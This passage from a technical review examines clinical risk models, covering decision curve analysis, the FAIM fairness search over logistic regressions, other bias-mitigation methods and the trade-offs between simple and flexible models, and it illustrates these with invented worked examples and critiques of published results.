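Decision curve analysis measures the effect on decisions directly. It calculates the net benefit of a model at a chosen threshold t:

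net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

The fraction t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. At a threshold of 10% it is one ninth, so the harm of nine false alarms equals the benefit of finding one case. A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and compares the model with treating everybody and treating nobody.

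In the following invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome and the threshold is 10%.

| Model | Cases flagged | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80 | 270 | 50 |
| Flexible learner, well calibrated | 82 | 252 | 54 |
| Same flexible learner, risks too high | 90 | 450 | 40 |
| Treat everybody | 100 | 900 | 0 |

The flexible learner's better ranking is equivalent to finding four more cases per 1,000 patients with no more false alarms. That might justify replacing the regression in a national screening programme, but perhaps not in a clinic that sees 200 such patients a year and would have to maintain software it cannot inspect. In this example, if the flexible learner overstates the risks, its AUC stays the same but it becomes worse than the regression, because the harm from poor calibration outweighs the benefit of better ranking.

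Something similar can happen with real patients. *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models* used data from a second hospital to test how well ten algorithms predicted cardiac complications after surgery. The algorithm with the highest AUC there (0.738) was poorly calibrated and useful only at some thresholds. The models were trained on data with only 27 complications, so the poor calibration is unsurprising.

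A large gain in AUC may also have little effect if the threshold is badly chosen. In the thrombosis data of Wu and colleagues, TabPFN's AUC was 0.08 higher than that of logistic regression. But at the thresholds they used, TabPFN flagged only 8% of the patients with thrombosis and logistic regression 0.3%, so neither would have been much use in intensive care. A lower threshold might make TabPFN's better ranking useful. For influenza-associated aspergillosis, a dangerous fungal infection, Wu and colleagues recommend thresholds below 30% and name logistic regression among the suitable models. But 85% of the patients in that dataset had the infection, so at such a threshold treating everybody would do nearly as well as any model.

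Researchers still rarely report net benefit, and only six of the 90 perinatal studies did. *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, on acute kidney injury, reports that TabPFN, one of the newer methods, had a higher net benefit than the alternatives over a broad range of thresholds. The study also included a logistic regression with eight routine variables, meant to represent a simplified clinical assessment. Any advantage over that model could come from additional predictors as well as from the method, so the comparison cannot show how much a hospital would gain by replacing a logistic regression that uses the full set of predictors.

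## Bias-mitigation experiments that start from a logistic regression

Researchers may also want to replace a baseline because it treats groups unequally, even if it is accurate enough. They can do this without a flexible learner by reweighting the training data before fitting a logistic regression, adding a fairness penalty during fitting, or altering the predictions afterwards. Liu and colleagues' FAIM (fairness-aware interpretable modeling) instead searches the logistic regressions that predict nearly as well as the baseline and selects one with smaller gaps between groups, so the final model still has a coefficient table.

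Both of their datasets concern hospital admission from the emergency department. The models use age, race, sex, vital signs, oxygen saturation, triage category and recent hospital use, and the Boston models also use a pain score. *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that 47% of 418,100 visits in Boston and 37% of 1.7 million in Singapore ended in admission. In Boston, the hospital admitted 53% of white patients, 39% of black and Asian patients and 35% of Hispanic patients, before any adjustment for age or illness.

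### How FAIM searches for a fairer model

The search begins with four regressions fitted to 70% of the visits. One, the fairness-unaware baseline, uses all the predictors, and the other three leave out race, sex or both.

For each fitted regression, the software draws random coefficient vectors from a multivariate normal distribution N(β\*, kΣ\*), where β\* is the vector of maximum likelihood estimates and Σ\* is their covariance matrix. The software also picks the multiplier k at random, within limits the researchers set. Larger values of k tend to produce coefficients further from the estimates.

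The software then discards every vector that predicts too poorly. The vectors that survive form a Rashomon set, named after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event:

R = { β : E[L(β)] ≤ (1 + ε₀) E[L(β\*)] }

E[L] is the expected loss, which for logistic regression is the average negative log-likelihood, and ε₀ is the tolerance. Researchers can use AUC instead and keep the models whose AUC is at least (1 − ε₀) times the best one. Models from a regression without race or sex are included only if the best of them is within the tolerance of the baseline. The tolerance can therefore apply twice, so the overall tolerance is ε = (1 + ε₀)² − 1. Earlier studies often set ε at 5%, which makes ε₀ about 2.5%. In Boston, where the baseline's AUC is 0.79, an ε of 5% would include models with AUCs as low as about 0.75.

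Liu and colleagues collected 800 models for each hospital and ranked them on another 10% of the visits. Their fairness ranking index combines three gaps. Two are the equal opportunity gap and the equalized odds gap, and the third is the largest difference between groups in the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. With these as m₁, m₂ and m₃,

FRI = 1 / (m₁m₂ + m₂m₃ + m₃m₁)

The index is based on a radar chart that plots the three gaps as distances from the centre along evenly spaced axes. The area of the resulting triangle is proportional to the sum in the index's denominator, so a smaller triangle gives a higher index. The Boston baseline had gaps of 0.316, 0.316 and 0.301 on the test data, for an index of 3.4. FAIM's chosen model had gaps of 0.134, 0.147 and 0.140, for an index of 16.9.

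The index gives extra weight to differences in sensitivity. When the sensitivity gap is larger than the false positive gap, the equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps both equal the sensitivity gap, so it is counted twice. A researcher who added a fourth metric would have to choose the order of the metrics, because the formula multiplies only those next to each other on the chart.

Finally, clinicians can inspect the top-ranked models on an interactive display and pick a lower-ranked one for clinical reasons. In Boston, nine of the top ten models left out both race and sex. In Singapore, all ten left out race, but six kept sex. Liu and colleagues chose the top model in each case, and justified keeping sex in Singapore on the grounds that admissions there had no known sex bias. Because clinical judgment agreed with the index both times, the study doesn't show what happens when clinicians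 disagree with it. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* found 33 studies that involved clinicians, who helped to evaluate or validate the system in 16 of them.

### Results in Boston and Singapore

Liu and colleagues compared the chosen models with the baseline and six alternatives on the remaining 20% of visits. The gap in the table is the equal opportunity gap across all combinations of race and sex. The "mean" columns give the average of sensitivity and specificity, calculated from the study's published figures.

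| Method | Boston gap | Boston AUC | Boston mean | Singapore gap | Singapore AUC | Singapore mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.316 | 0.790 | 0.720 | 0.299 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| Race and sex dropped | 0.159 | 0.787 | 0.718 | 0.252 | 0.803 | 0.732 |
| FAIM | 0.134 | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.234 | 0.802 | 0.733 |
| Reweighing | 0.206 | 0.789 | 0.720 | 0.244 | 0.803 | 0.731 |
| Fair-GLM | 0.146 | 0.786 | 0.717 | 0.260 | 0.802 | 0.732 |
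| Reductions | 0.037 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.035 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Equalized-odds post-processing | 0.734 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| Adnet | 0.158 | 0.743 | 0.682 | 0.357 | 0.748 | 0.685 |

FAIM cut the Boston gap by more than half and lost 0.004 in AUC. At the study's thresholds, it correctly predicted about five more admissions and raised about seven more false alarms per 1,000 visits. Liu and colleagues call two methods comparable when the confidence intervals of their AUCs overlap. This is a lenient rule for models tested on the same patients, but a loss of 0.004 would matter little to most hospitals even if it were statistically certain.

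Reweighing changes how much each patient counts when the model is fitted. A patient in group a with outcome y gets the weight P(a)P(y) / P(a, y), which is the frequency the combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its actual frequency. With groups defined by race alone, an admitted Hispanic patient in Boston would get a weight of 1.35 and an admitted white patient 0.89. After weighting, every group has an admission rate of 47%. A regression fitted to these data tends to overstate the risk for Hispanic patients and understate it for white patients, relative to the recorded admissions.

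Fair-GLM penalizes the likelihood for differences between groups. Adnet is a neural network trained against a second network, which is trained to recover the sensitive variables. Adnet was less accurate than the regressions in both cities and had a larger gap than the baseline in Singapore.

The reductions method refits the regression repeatedly, each time penalizing the remaining differences in error rates between groups more heavily, and combines the fits. It almost eliminated the gap, but Liu and colleagues conclude that it "heavily degraded" classification performance. That is true in Singapore, where sensitivity fell from 71% to 54%. In Boston, the apparent loss comes largely from how AUC is calculated for yes-or-no predictions. Reductions produced no probabilities, and the AUC of a yes-or-no prediction is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. When the baseline's predictions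 are also reduced to yes or no, it scores 0.720 and reductions 0.706, a loss of 0.014 rather than the apparent 0.084. This comparison slightly favors the baseline, because its threshold was chosen with Youden's index, which maximizes that average. A Boston hospital that wanted only a yes-or-no flag could reasonably prefer reductions to FAIM. Compared with using the baseline, the hospital would miss about 27 more admissions per 1,000 visits and have 16 fewer false alarms, but it would have no odds ratios and no threshold to adjust.

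Equalized-odds post-processing reverses some of the baseline's yes-or-no predictions at random, with probabilities that differ by group. Its purpose is to close the gap between groups, but the gap more than doubled in both cities. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness, which they say works worse with many subgroups. Randomness alone can hardly produce a gap of 73 percentage points, because even Asian patients, the smallest racial group in Boston, had about 1,400 admissions in the test data. The software may have equalized the rates between broader groups than the ten used to measure the gap. Whatever the cause, this result is weak evidence against post-processing in general.

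### How much of the gain comes from dropping race and sex

Liu and colleagues report that FAIM improved the three fairness metrics by 54% to 58% in Boston and by 18% to 22% in Singapore, relative to a baseline that includes race and sex. Deleting those two predictors and refitting the regression would achieve most of this improvement. In Boston, the deletion lowers the gap from 0.316 to 0.159, which is 86% of FAIM's improvement. In Singapore, it lowers the gap from 0.299 to 0.252, or 72%. Against a baseline without race and sex, the same FAIM models would have improved the metrics by 8% to 16% in Boston and by about 7% in Singapore.

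They report these smaller figures, yet describe FAIM's advantages as extending "well beyond" dropping the sensitive variables. The table does not support such strong wording. The further reduction of 0.025 in Boston depends on the sensitivities in the two most extreme subgroups, and sampling error alone is around 0.02 for Asian women or men. The difference between the models is probably estimated somewhat more precisely than that suggests, because both were tested on the same patients. Fair-GLM achieved about half of the 0.025 reduction.

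In Singapore, FAIM's model also differs in two ways from the regression it is compared with, since it keeps sex as a predictor and adjusts the other coefficients. Refitting the regression with only race removed would show how much of the remaining 0.018 comes from each change.

Breaking the gaps down by race and sex separately shows where the improvement occurred.

| Largest difference between groups | Baseline | Race and sex dropped | FAIM |
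|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, sensitivity by race | 0.251 | 0.133 | 0.122 |
| Boston, specificity by race | 0.224 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Boston, sensitivity by sex | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| Singapore, sensitivity by race | 0.264 | 0.223 | 0.211 |
| Singapore, specificity by race | 0.170 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Singapore, specificity by sex | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

Most of the racial gap in Singapore remained after race was removed from the model, as one would expect if age, triage category and earlier visits differ between the groups and predict admission. In Boston, race itself accounted for about half of the gap in sensitivity. The only gap that grew was the small difference in specificity between men and women in Singapore.

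Dropping race may worsen calibration within racial groups, which Liu and colleagues did not include among their performance measures. Whether that would be harmful depends on whether the recorded admission decisions were right. If doctors sent too many Hispanic patients home, a model that reproduces the 35% admission rate reproduces their mistake. The equal opportunity gap has the same problem, because it counts a patient as a true case only if the hospital admitted them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics become unreliable when the outcome lacks a trustworthy ground truth.

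Dropping race also made UTICalc fairer. This model estimates whether a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection, and its developers aim for a sensitivity of at least 95%. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* compared the original version with a revision that omits race, using sensitivity in black and non-black children, and found the revision significantly better on equal opportunity (P < 0.0001).

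Removing demographic predictors can reduce performance much more, however. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025), which combines several types of data from hospital records, found that omitting demographic features reduced bias but often lowered predictive performance considerably. The difference from Liu and colleagues' result may be due to age, which FAME treats as a sensitive attribute alongside ethnicity and insurance. Liu and colleagues kept age in every model because it predicts admission so well. Dropping sensitive variables has little effect on performance when they add little to the prediction, as was the case for race and sex in the emergency departments.

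### What changes in the odds ratios

Since FAIM's model is a logistic regression, a reader can compare its odds ratios with the baseline's to see what the search changed. Most of the ratios barely changed, and triage category kept its importance in both cities. Apart from the missing terms for race and sex, the change Liu and colleagues emphasize is a weaker pain-score term in Boston.

In the Boston data, patients sent home had a higher average pain score (4.7) than those admitted (3.6), presumably because many painful injuries do not need a hospital bed. A high score therefore tends to lower the predicted risk of admission. Liu and colleagues suspect sex bias in the pain score. If, for example, women report more pain than men with the same illness, the baseline would underestimate women's need for a bed, and weakening the pain term would correct some of the error.

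Because the model is readable, an emergency physician can judge whether the explanation is plausible. But FAIM's added effect on fairness was small. Dropping race and sex had already reduced the difference in sensitivity between men and women from 7.4 to 2.5 percentage points, and FAIM's changes to all the remaining coefficients reduced it only to 1.8.

Some of the change in the pain term may also be accidental. The chosen coefficients are a single random draw that ranked first among 800, so a coefficient can differ from the baseline's without contributing to fairness. Researchers could check this by comparing the pain coefficient in the 50 fairest and the 50 least fair models that drop the same variables. If the distributions overlap almost completely, the weaker term in the chosen model is probably accidental. They should also compare FAIM's odds ratios with those of the regression refitted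 without race and sex, because pain and the other predictors take over some of the weight of dropped variables, and that shift would otherwise look like a result of the search.

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, studied similar changes after applying reductions to four kinds of model. Reductions leaves no single coefficient table, so they used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual predictors. They ranked predictors by the average size of these contributions before and after mitigation and calculated the rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the order is unchanged. With n predictors that each move d places,

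ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In the data behind UTICalc, which have seven predictors, logistic regression had a ρ of 0.96, equivalent to only two neighbouring predictors swapping places. The neural network had a ρ of 0.61, which requires much more reordering. Logistic regression was about as stable in data on bleeding among patients taking anticoagulants (0.96) and on reoffending (0.95).

Anderson and Visweswaran's significance test is misleading. Its null hypothesis is that the two rankings are unrelated, and they treat a failure to reject it as a sign that the rankings differ. For logistic regression among black children, ρ was 0.89, but they mark this as a significant difference because the P-value was above 0.001. With only seven predictors, even very similar rankings can fail such a strict test. The correlations are more informative, and they suggest that clinicians would find the order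 of predictors in a mitigated logistic regression familiar. They don't show whether a predictor's effect halved or changed sign while keeping its rank, which a comparison of odds ratios would.

### Why the significance tests are weaker for the chosen model

Liu and colleagues calculate standard errors for FAIM's coefficients from the Fisher information, as software does for any logistic regression, and report odds ratios with confidence intervals. The formula can be applied to any set of coefficients, but the results have their usual interpretation only if the coefficients are the maximum likelihood estimates, which FAIM's are not.

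The tolerance allows large departures from those estimates. Moving one coefficient z standard errors from its estimate and refitting the others lowers the log-likelihood by about z²/2. The Boston training data contain about 293,000 visits. If the average loss is 0.55 per visit, a plausible value for a model with an AUC of 0.79, the total loss is about 161,000. A tolerance of 2.5% then allows the log-likelihood to fall by about 4,000, so a model could remain in the Rashomon set with a single coefficient roughly 90 standard errors from its estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends only 1.96 standard errors to each side, although the chosen model need not be near the limit of the tolerance.

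Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pain coefficient is −0.050 in the baseline and −0.020 in the fairest model, with a standard error of about 0.001 in both. The fairest model's confidence interval runs from −0.022 to −0.018, which excludes −0.050, the value that fits the data best. The z statistic goes from −50 to −20, so pain is "less significant", but this is because the researchers chose a model that gives pain less weight, not because they found evidence that it is less strongly associated with admission.

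The standard error also leaves out the uncertainty from drawing candidate models at random and then selecting one. If Liu and colleagues repeated the study on new patients, they would draw another 800 models and might select one with quite different coefficients. FAIM's intervals are about as wide as the baseline's, but this is not reassuring, because Fisher information depends on the coefficients only through the predicted risks, which are similar in all the models.

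Liu and colleagues list "room for improvement" in how they obtain confidence intervals for the new odds ratios among the study's limitations. One improvement would be to bootstrap the whole procedure, repeating the sampling, ranking and selection on many resampled datasets. Another would be to report the baseline's intervals as evidence about associations and present FAIM's coefficients only as weights for calculating a risk.

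If the researchers decided in advance to omit race and sex, the regression refitted without them has neither problem. Its coefficients are maximum likelihood estimates, and its tests have their ordinary meaning. A Boston hospital that values the coefficient table for its tests must therefore choose between valid intervals with a gap of 0.159 and doubtful ones with a gap of 0.134. The second option is hard to justify when logistic regression was chosen for its "statistical functionality".

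### Searching among equally accurate models

FAIM's premise, that many models predict about equally well but treat groups differently, has support beyond its results in these hospitals. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) trained many models on small random subsets of the same data and evaluated them on the full population. For many datasets and methods, the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions varied much more than accuracy did. Retraining produces coefficients that are easier to interpret than those from FAIM's sampling, because each candidate's coefficients are estimated from a known set of patients, although choosing the fairest candidate still biases its statistical tests.

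Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, asked how much fairness a deliberate search gains over picking one of the accurate models at random. They considered every possible way of assigning yes or no to N people, which gives 2^N models, and kept those with accuracy within ε of the best possible classifier. The fairest of these was much fairer than a typical one. They also proved that as N grows, the average accuracy of the models in the set approaches ε below the best, because the number of models rises so steeply with the number of permitted errors that nearly all of them make close to the maximum allowed.

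These results probably exaggerate what a clinical researcher can achieve with logistic regression. Many of the 2^N models follow no rule that could be applied to a new patient, and Dai and colleagues note that supervised learning may be unable to find some of them. FAIM draws its candidates from a distribution centred on the best logistic regression, which may be why the AUC of its chosen Boston model was only 0.001 lower than that of the refitted regression.

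A fairness gain found by searching could also disappear in new patients. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested this on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, and found that the reductions in disparity held up on unseen data for every model and search method it tried. The search could still miss the model that later proved the fairest. Liu and colleagues guarded against a gain that disappears on unseen data by testing FAIM on data they had used neither to draw nor to rank the models. This test does not account for changes in the patients or in admission policy after the study.

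Two models with equal accuracy can also make different predictions for the same person. As *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) explains, if two models are each wrong about 10% of people, they can disagree about as many as 20%, because their errors may fall on different people. The Boston baseline and FAIM's model are each wrong about 28% of visits, so they could disagree about up to 56%. Their coefficients are so similar that the real figure is surely far lower, but neither the AUC nor the gap measures it. A hospital considering a switch should count the patients whose prediction would change and look at some of their records. Researchers seldom focus on individuals in this way. All the studies in the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* assessed fairness between groups.

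### The cost of fairness penalties

Liu and colleagues present FAIM as evidence that researchers can improve fairness without sacrificing performance. An influential earlier study reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions from three sources: Stanford's hospital records, American insurance claims and intensive care records from Boston. The largest source covered eight million patients. They minimized

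average loss + λR

where R measures how far the distributions of predicted risk differ between groups and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried ten values of λ, from 0.001 to 10, in 25 combinations of data source, outcome and sensitive attribute.

Penalties aimed at equalized odds or equal opportunity lowered performance within every group, with few exceptions, and generally worsened calibration. When patients at Stanford were grouped by sex and the outcome was readmission, the strongest equal opportunity penalty increased the violation it was supposed to reduce. Penalties aimed at demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group regardless of the true outcomes, had more varied effects. One of them raised the AUC for readmission among black patients from 0.66 to 0.69.

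The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues stopped at a gap of 0.134 in Boston and 0.234 in Singapore, and most of the improvement came from removing predictors that contributed almost nothing to AUC. Pfohl and colleagues used much stronger mitigation, including penalties large enough to dominate the fitting. When Liu and colleagues brought the gap close to zero with reductions, they also lost predictive performance, modestly in Boston and heavily in Singapore. Pfohl and colleagues note that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with methods that impose fairness as a constraint. Their neural networks also used tens or hundreds of thousands of features, so their figures do not transfer directly to a regression with a dozen predictors.

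Anderson and Visweswaran estimate the effect of bias mitigation on logistic regression more directly, because the reductions method imposes a fairness constraint. In the urinary infection data, accuracy fell from 73% to 64% and AUC from 0.78 to 0.74. In the reoffending data, each fell by only 0.01. The infection test set had 387 children, and Anderson and Visweswaran suggest that mitigation lowers performance more in small datasets.

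Their bleeding data, on which mitigation barely reduced performance, are poor evidence for this. Only 2.3% of those patients had a major bleed, but the logistic regression's reported accuracy (68%), precision (67%) and sensitivity (70%) are possible together only if about half of the test cases had one. The researchers probably added copied or synthetic bleeding cases before splitting the data into training and test sets. That would also explain why random forests reached an AUC of 0.99 while logistic regression reached 0.74.

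Combining several mitigation methods does not reliably help. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) presents software that applies twelve methods, alone and together, to logistic regression and six other kinds of model. Souligne and colleagues first created artificial clinical datasets, each with one known type of bias, such as a severely underrepresented group. Methods designed for a particular bias generally reduced it, and combinations reduced gaps further on average, with a modest loss of performance. When the team then predicted strokes over two years in real patients with atrial fibrillation, some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, but others did nothing or made matters worse. The artificial datasets favored the methods because each was built around the problem that a method was meant to solve, whereas in a real hospital nobody knows in advance which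 kinds of bias are present.

The choice of method also depends on what a hospital can change. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of medication for opioid addiction, recommends reweighing as a simple first step for teams that can retrain a model, and reductions for those that need explicit control over error rates. If a vendor supplied the model and the hospital cannot refit it, adjusting the threshold for each group may be the only option. This leaves a logistic regression's coefficients, intervals and predicted risks unchanged. But clinicians would then treat two patients with the same predicted risk differently because of their race or sex, and the hospital would have to defend that openly.

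## Whether a simple model treats groups worse than a flexible one

FAIM and most of the other mitigation methods keep the form of the logistic regression and change its coefficients, training weights or thresholds. But the form can also cause gaps between groups. Without interaction terms, a regression has one coefficient per predictor, so a symptom multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor in every group, even if the true factors differ. A flexible model can learn such differences without having them specified, which is a reason to expect it to treat small groups better.

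### One coefficient for two groups

Suppose a symptom helps identify a disease in group A but not in group B. In this invented example, group A has 9,000 patients and group B has 1,000. In each group, half the patients have the symptom and 20% have the disease. The regression has one term for the symptom and one for the group.

| Patients | True risk | Predicted, shared coefficient | Predicted, with interaction |
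|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, symptom | 30% | 29% | 30% |
| Group A, no symptom | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Group B, symptom | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| Group B, no symptom | 20% | 11% | 20% |

The true odds ratio for the symptom is 3.9 in group A and 1 in group B, and the shared estimate is 3.3. This makes predictions wrong by one percentage point in the large group and nine points in the small one. In general, the shared log odds ratio is close to an average of the groups' log odds ratios, each weighted by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. This weight grows in proportion to the number of patients, so the larger group has more influence on the estimate. With equal numbers from each group, the predictions would be 25% and 15%, off by five points for every patient.

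The group term does not help here because the disease is equally common in both groups, which makes the term's coefficient zero. Even a nonzero coefficient would add the same amount to the log odds of every group member, so it could not change how much the symptom matters. Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024) make the same criticism of group indicators in health-care models in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*. Their example of effects that vary by group is heart attacks, whose signs differ between men and women.

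Adding an interaction between symptom and group corrects every predicted risk but may widen the gap in sensitivity between the groups. Suppose clinicians act on risks of 25% or more. The shared-coefficient model flags everyone with the symptom, which finds 75% of the cases in group A and 50% in group B. The corrected model flags nobody in group B, because no one there has a risk above 20%, so the gap grows from 25 to 75 points. At a threshold of 15%, the corrected model flags everyone in group B, and the gap is 25 points in group B's favor.

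### What a group indicator guarantees

A group indicator makes the group's average predicted risk equal its observed rate in the development data, because maximum likelihood sets the sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ) over the group to zero. Without the indicator, only the sum over all patients is certain to be zero. For two groups, this means

n_A(ȳ_A − p̄_A) = −n_B(ȳ_B − p̄_B)

where n is the size of the group, ȳ its observed rate and p̄ its average predicted risk. The total errors cancel, but the error per patient is larger in the smaller group. If group A is nine times as large and its predictions are on average one point too low, those for group B are nine points too high.

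The guarantee covers only each group's average risk. In the table above, the average for group B is right although every individual risk is wrong. A penalty also weakens the guarantee. With an L2 penalty, the group's sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ) equals 2λβ_g instead of zero, so the model understates the average risk of a group with a positive coefficient.

Matching each group's observed rate can conflict with equal error rates. Let π be the share of a group with the disease, s the sensitivity, and v the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Counting patients gives the false positive rate:

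f = s × π / (1 − π) × (1 − v) / v

If sensitivity is 80% and positive predictive value is 50% in both groups, the false positive rate is 20% where a fifth of patients have the disease and 9% where a tenth do. Equalizing the false positive rates would require the groups to differ in sensitivity or positive predictive value. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) states the broader result that equalized odds, sufficiency and independence generally cannot all hold at once. Sufficiency means that patients with the same predicted risk have the same outcome rate whatever their group, and independence is another name for demographic parity. The conflict comes from the difference in disease rates, so it also arises with a neural network.

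An indicator for a group with a low observed rate of the disease usually has a negative coefficient, which lowers the predicted risk of every member. As a result, fewer members who do have the disease reach the threshold. This is probably why dropping race and sex from the model halved the sensitivity gap in Boston.

*KAISEN* shows a conflict between calibration and equalized odds in simulated patients. It recalibrated a boosted-tree model separately within each insurance group, which improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the equalized odds gap in only 19. Choosing a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, reducing the average from 0.51 to 0.22.

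### Kleinberg and Mullainathan's case against simplicity

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) makes a more general argument against simple models. It considers a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits a fixed fraction of them. Applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D, and a function f gives each applicant's true merit. Efficiency is the average f of those admitted, and equity is the share of them from group D.

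The proof assumes that group membership has no effect on f once all of an applicant's features are known. It also assumes that every combination of features occurs in both groups, but that the higher the f of a combination, the larger the ratio of A to D among the people who have it. Finally, it assumes that different sets of applicants never have exactly the same average f by coincidence.

A simple rule, in their sense, sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring others, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average f. Selecting a few variables produces such a rule, as does a shallow decision tree. Their first theorem is that for every simple rule, some other rule is at least as efficient and equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both counts at some rate.

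Their example uses symbols, but numbers show the size of the improvement more clearly. Suppose f is 1 for applicants with two particular features and almost 0 for everyone else. The two groups are the same size. In group A, 90% have the first feature and 80% have the second. In group D, 10% have the first and 20% have the second. The features are independent within each group. A simple rule ranks applicants by the first feature only. The improved rule does the same, except that it puts the members of D who have both features, 1% of all applicants, at the top. The table shows the result when 37% of applicants are admitted.

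| Rule | Average f of those admitted | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.740 | 10.0% |
| Improved rule | 0.742 | 10.6% |
| Ranking by f, ties in favor of D | 1.000 | 2.7% |

The guaranteed improvement is tiny here. The rule that achieves it also uses group membership to rank members of D above members of A with the same f, and nothing in training a boosted-tree model for accuracy favors that ordering. Such a model would come closer to ranking by f, which is much more efficient but less equitable at this admission rate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the full model does not improve on the simple one in both respects. The theorem is therefore not evidence that replacing a regression with a flexible model would narrow a gap between groups.

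Their second theorem is more useful for interpreting a clinical regression. It shows that adding group membership to a simple rule that ignores it makes the rule more efficient and less equitable. In the example, applicants with the first feature have an average f of 0.8 in group A and 0.2 in group D. A decision-maker who cannot see the second feature but learns the group will prefer members of A, and will admit nobody from D if the admission rate is 45%. Someone who sees both features gains no efficiency from knowing the group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with laws that stopped employers from asking about criminal records. A field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in employer callbacks increased after such laws took effect. Similarly, a race coefficient in a short clinical model may stand in for predictors that the developers left out, and it may shrink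 if they add them.

The first theorem applies only loosely to logistic regression. A regression with one term per predictor gives nearly every combination of values its own risk, rather than averaging patients within cells. It resembles a simple rule when developers have dropped predictors or cut age into categories. The theorem also assumes that group has no effect once the features are known, so it does not cover the shared-coefficient problem, in which the same symptom means different things in different groups. The disadvantage condition may also be reversed in medicine. If a hospital offers extra support to its sickest patients, a disadvantaged group may well have more patients at the top of the ranking.

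Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, removes the disadvantage condition and replaces equity with a weighted sum of errors, in which wrongly rejecting members of D and wrongly accepting members of A count at least as much as the opposite errors. Simple classifiers that ignore group membership can still be improved in both accuracy and fairness. However, the proof again works by moving a small number of people from D up the ranking, and it still relies on the assumption that group has no effect given the features. The weighted sum also doesn't measure the gap between groups, so if sensitivity were already higher in D, finding more of its cases would improve Agarwal's score while widening the equal opportunity gap.

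### Regressions with group interactions

Researchers can solve the shared-coefficient problem without giving up regression. One option is to fit a separate model to each group, but a small group may have too few patients for stable estimates. Smolyak and colleagues propose a compromise called FAIR (functionally adaptive interaction regularization), in which every predictor interacts with group membership. They developed it for numerical outcomes. In the logistic version, a patient in group k has

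log(p / (1 − p)) = (β⁽⁰⁾ + β⁽ᵏ⁾) · x

where β⁽⁰⁾ contains the coefficients of a large reference group and β⁽ᵏ⁾ contains group k's departures from them. A LASSO penalty sets a departure to zero unless the data support it, so a small group borrows from the large one where their effects are similar. Each patient's weight is one divided by the size of the group, which gives all groups equal influence on the fit.

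The main simulation had a large group of 300 people and a small group of 100. Ten of the 30 predictors affected the outcome, and three of those had a coefficient of 1 in the large group and 3 in the small one. Without a penalty, a shared coefficient would be about 1.5, making the expected squared error about four times as large in the small group. FAIR predicted better for the small group than separate models or a model with a group indicator. An existing method, the joint LASSO, did almost as well but took 19 times as long to run.

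Smolyak and colleagues also predicted length of hospital stay using data from 2,000 patients with respiratory diagnoses and 200 with injuries. FAIR was the most accurate method for the injured patients but not for the respiratory patients. They consider FAIR unnecessary when groups are very similar or very different, or when every group is large.

*Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression* (Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues, 2026) applied the logistic version, FAIR-PLR, to a national survey of 452,344 American adults. The outcome was having thought about, planned or attempted suicide in the past year, which 6.4% reported. The paper measured gaps as ratios, dividing the best group's result by the worst group's, so 1 means no gap. The table compares FAIR-PLR with a penalized regression that has the same weights but no group interactions.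 Sensitivity is the share of all cases found among the 5% of people with the highest predicted risk.

| Groups defined by | AUC ratio, shared | AUC ratio, interactions | Sensitivity ratio, shared | Sensitivity ratio, interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| Sex | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Race | 1.12 | 1.06 | 2.70 | 1.60 |
| Body mass index | 1.03 | 1.03 | 2.43 | 1.49 |
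| Health insurance | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.41 |
| Rural or urban home | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

Adding interactions narrowed most of the gaps, with the largest changes in sensitivity for race and body mass index, but it made the sensitivity ratio slightly worse for age and sex. The ratios for race are imprecise because only 125 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander respondents had the outcome. About 25 of them are in the test data, which gives that group's AUC a standard error of roughly 0.045.

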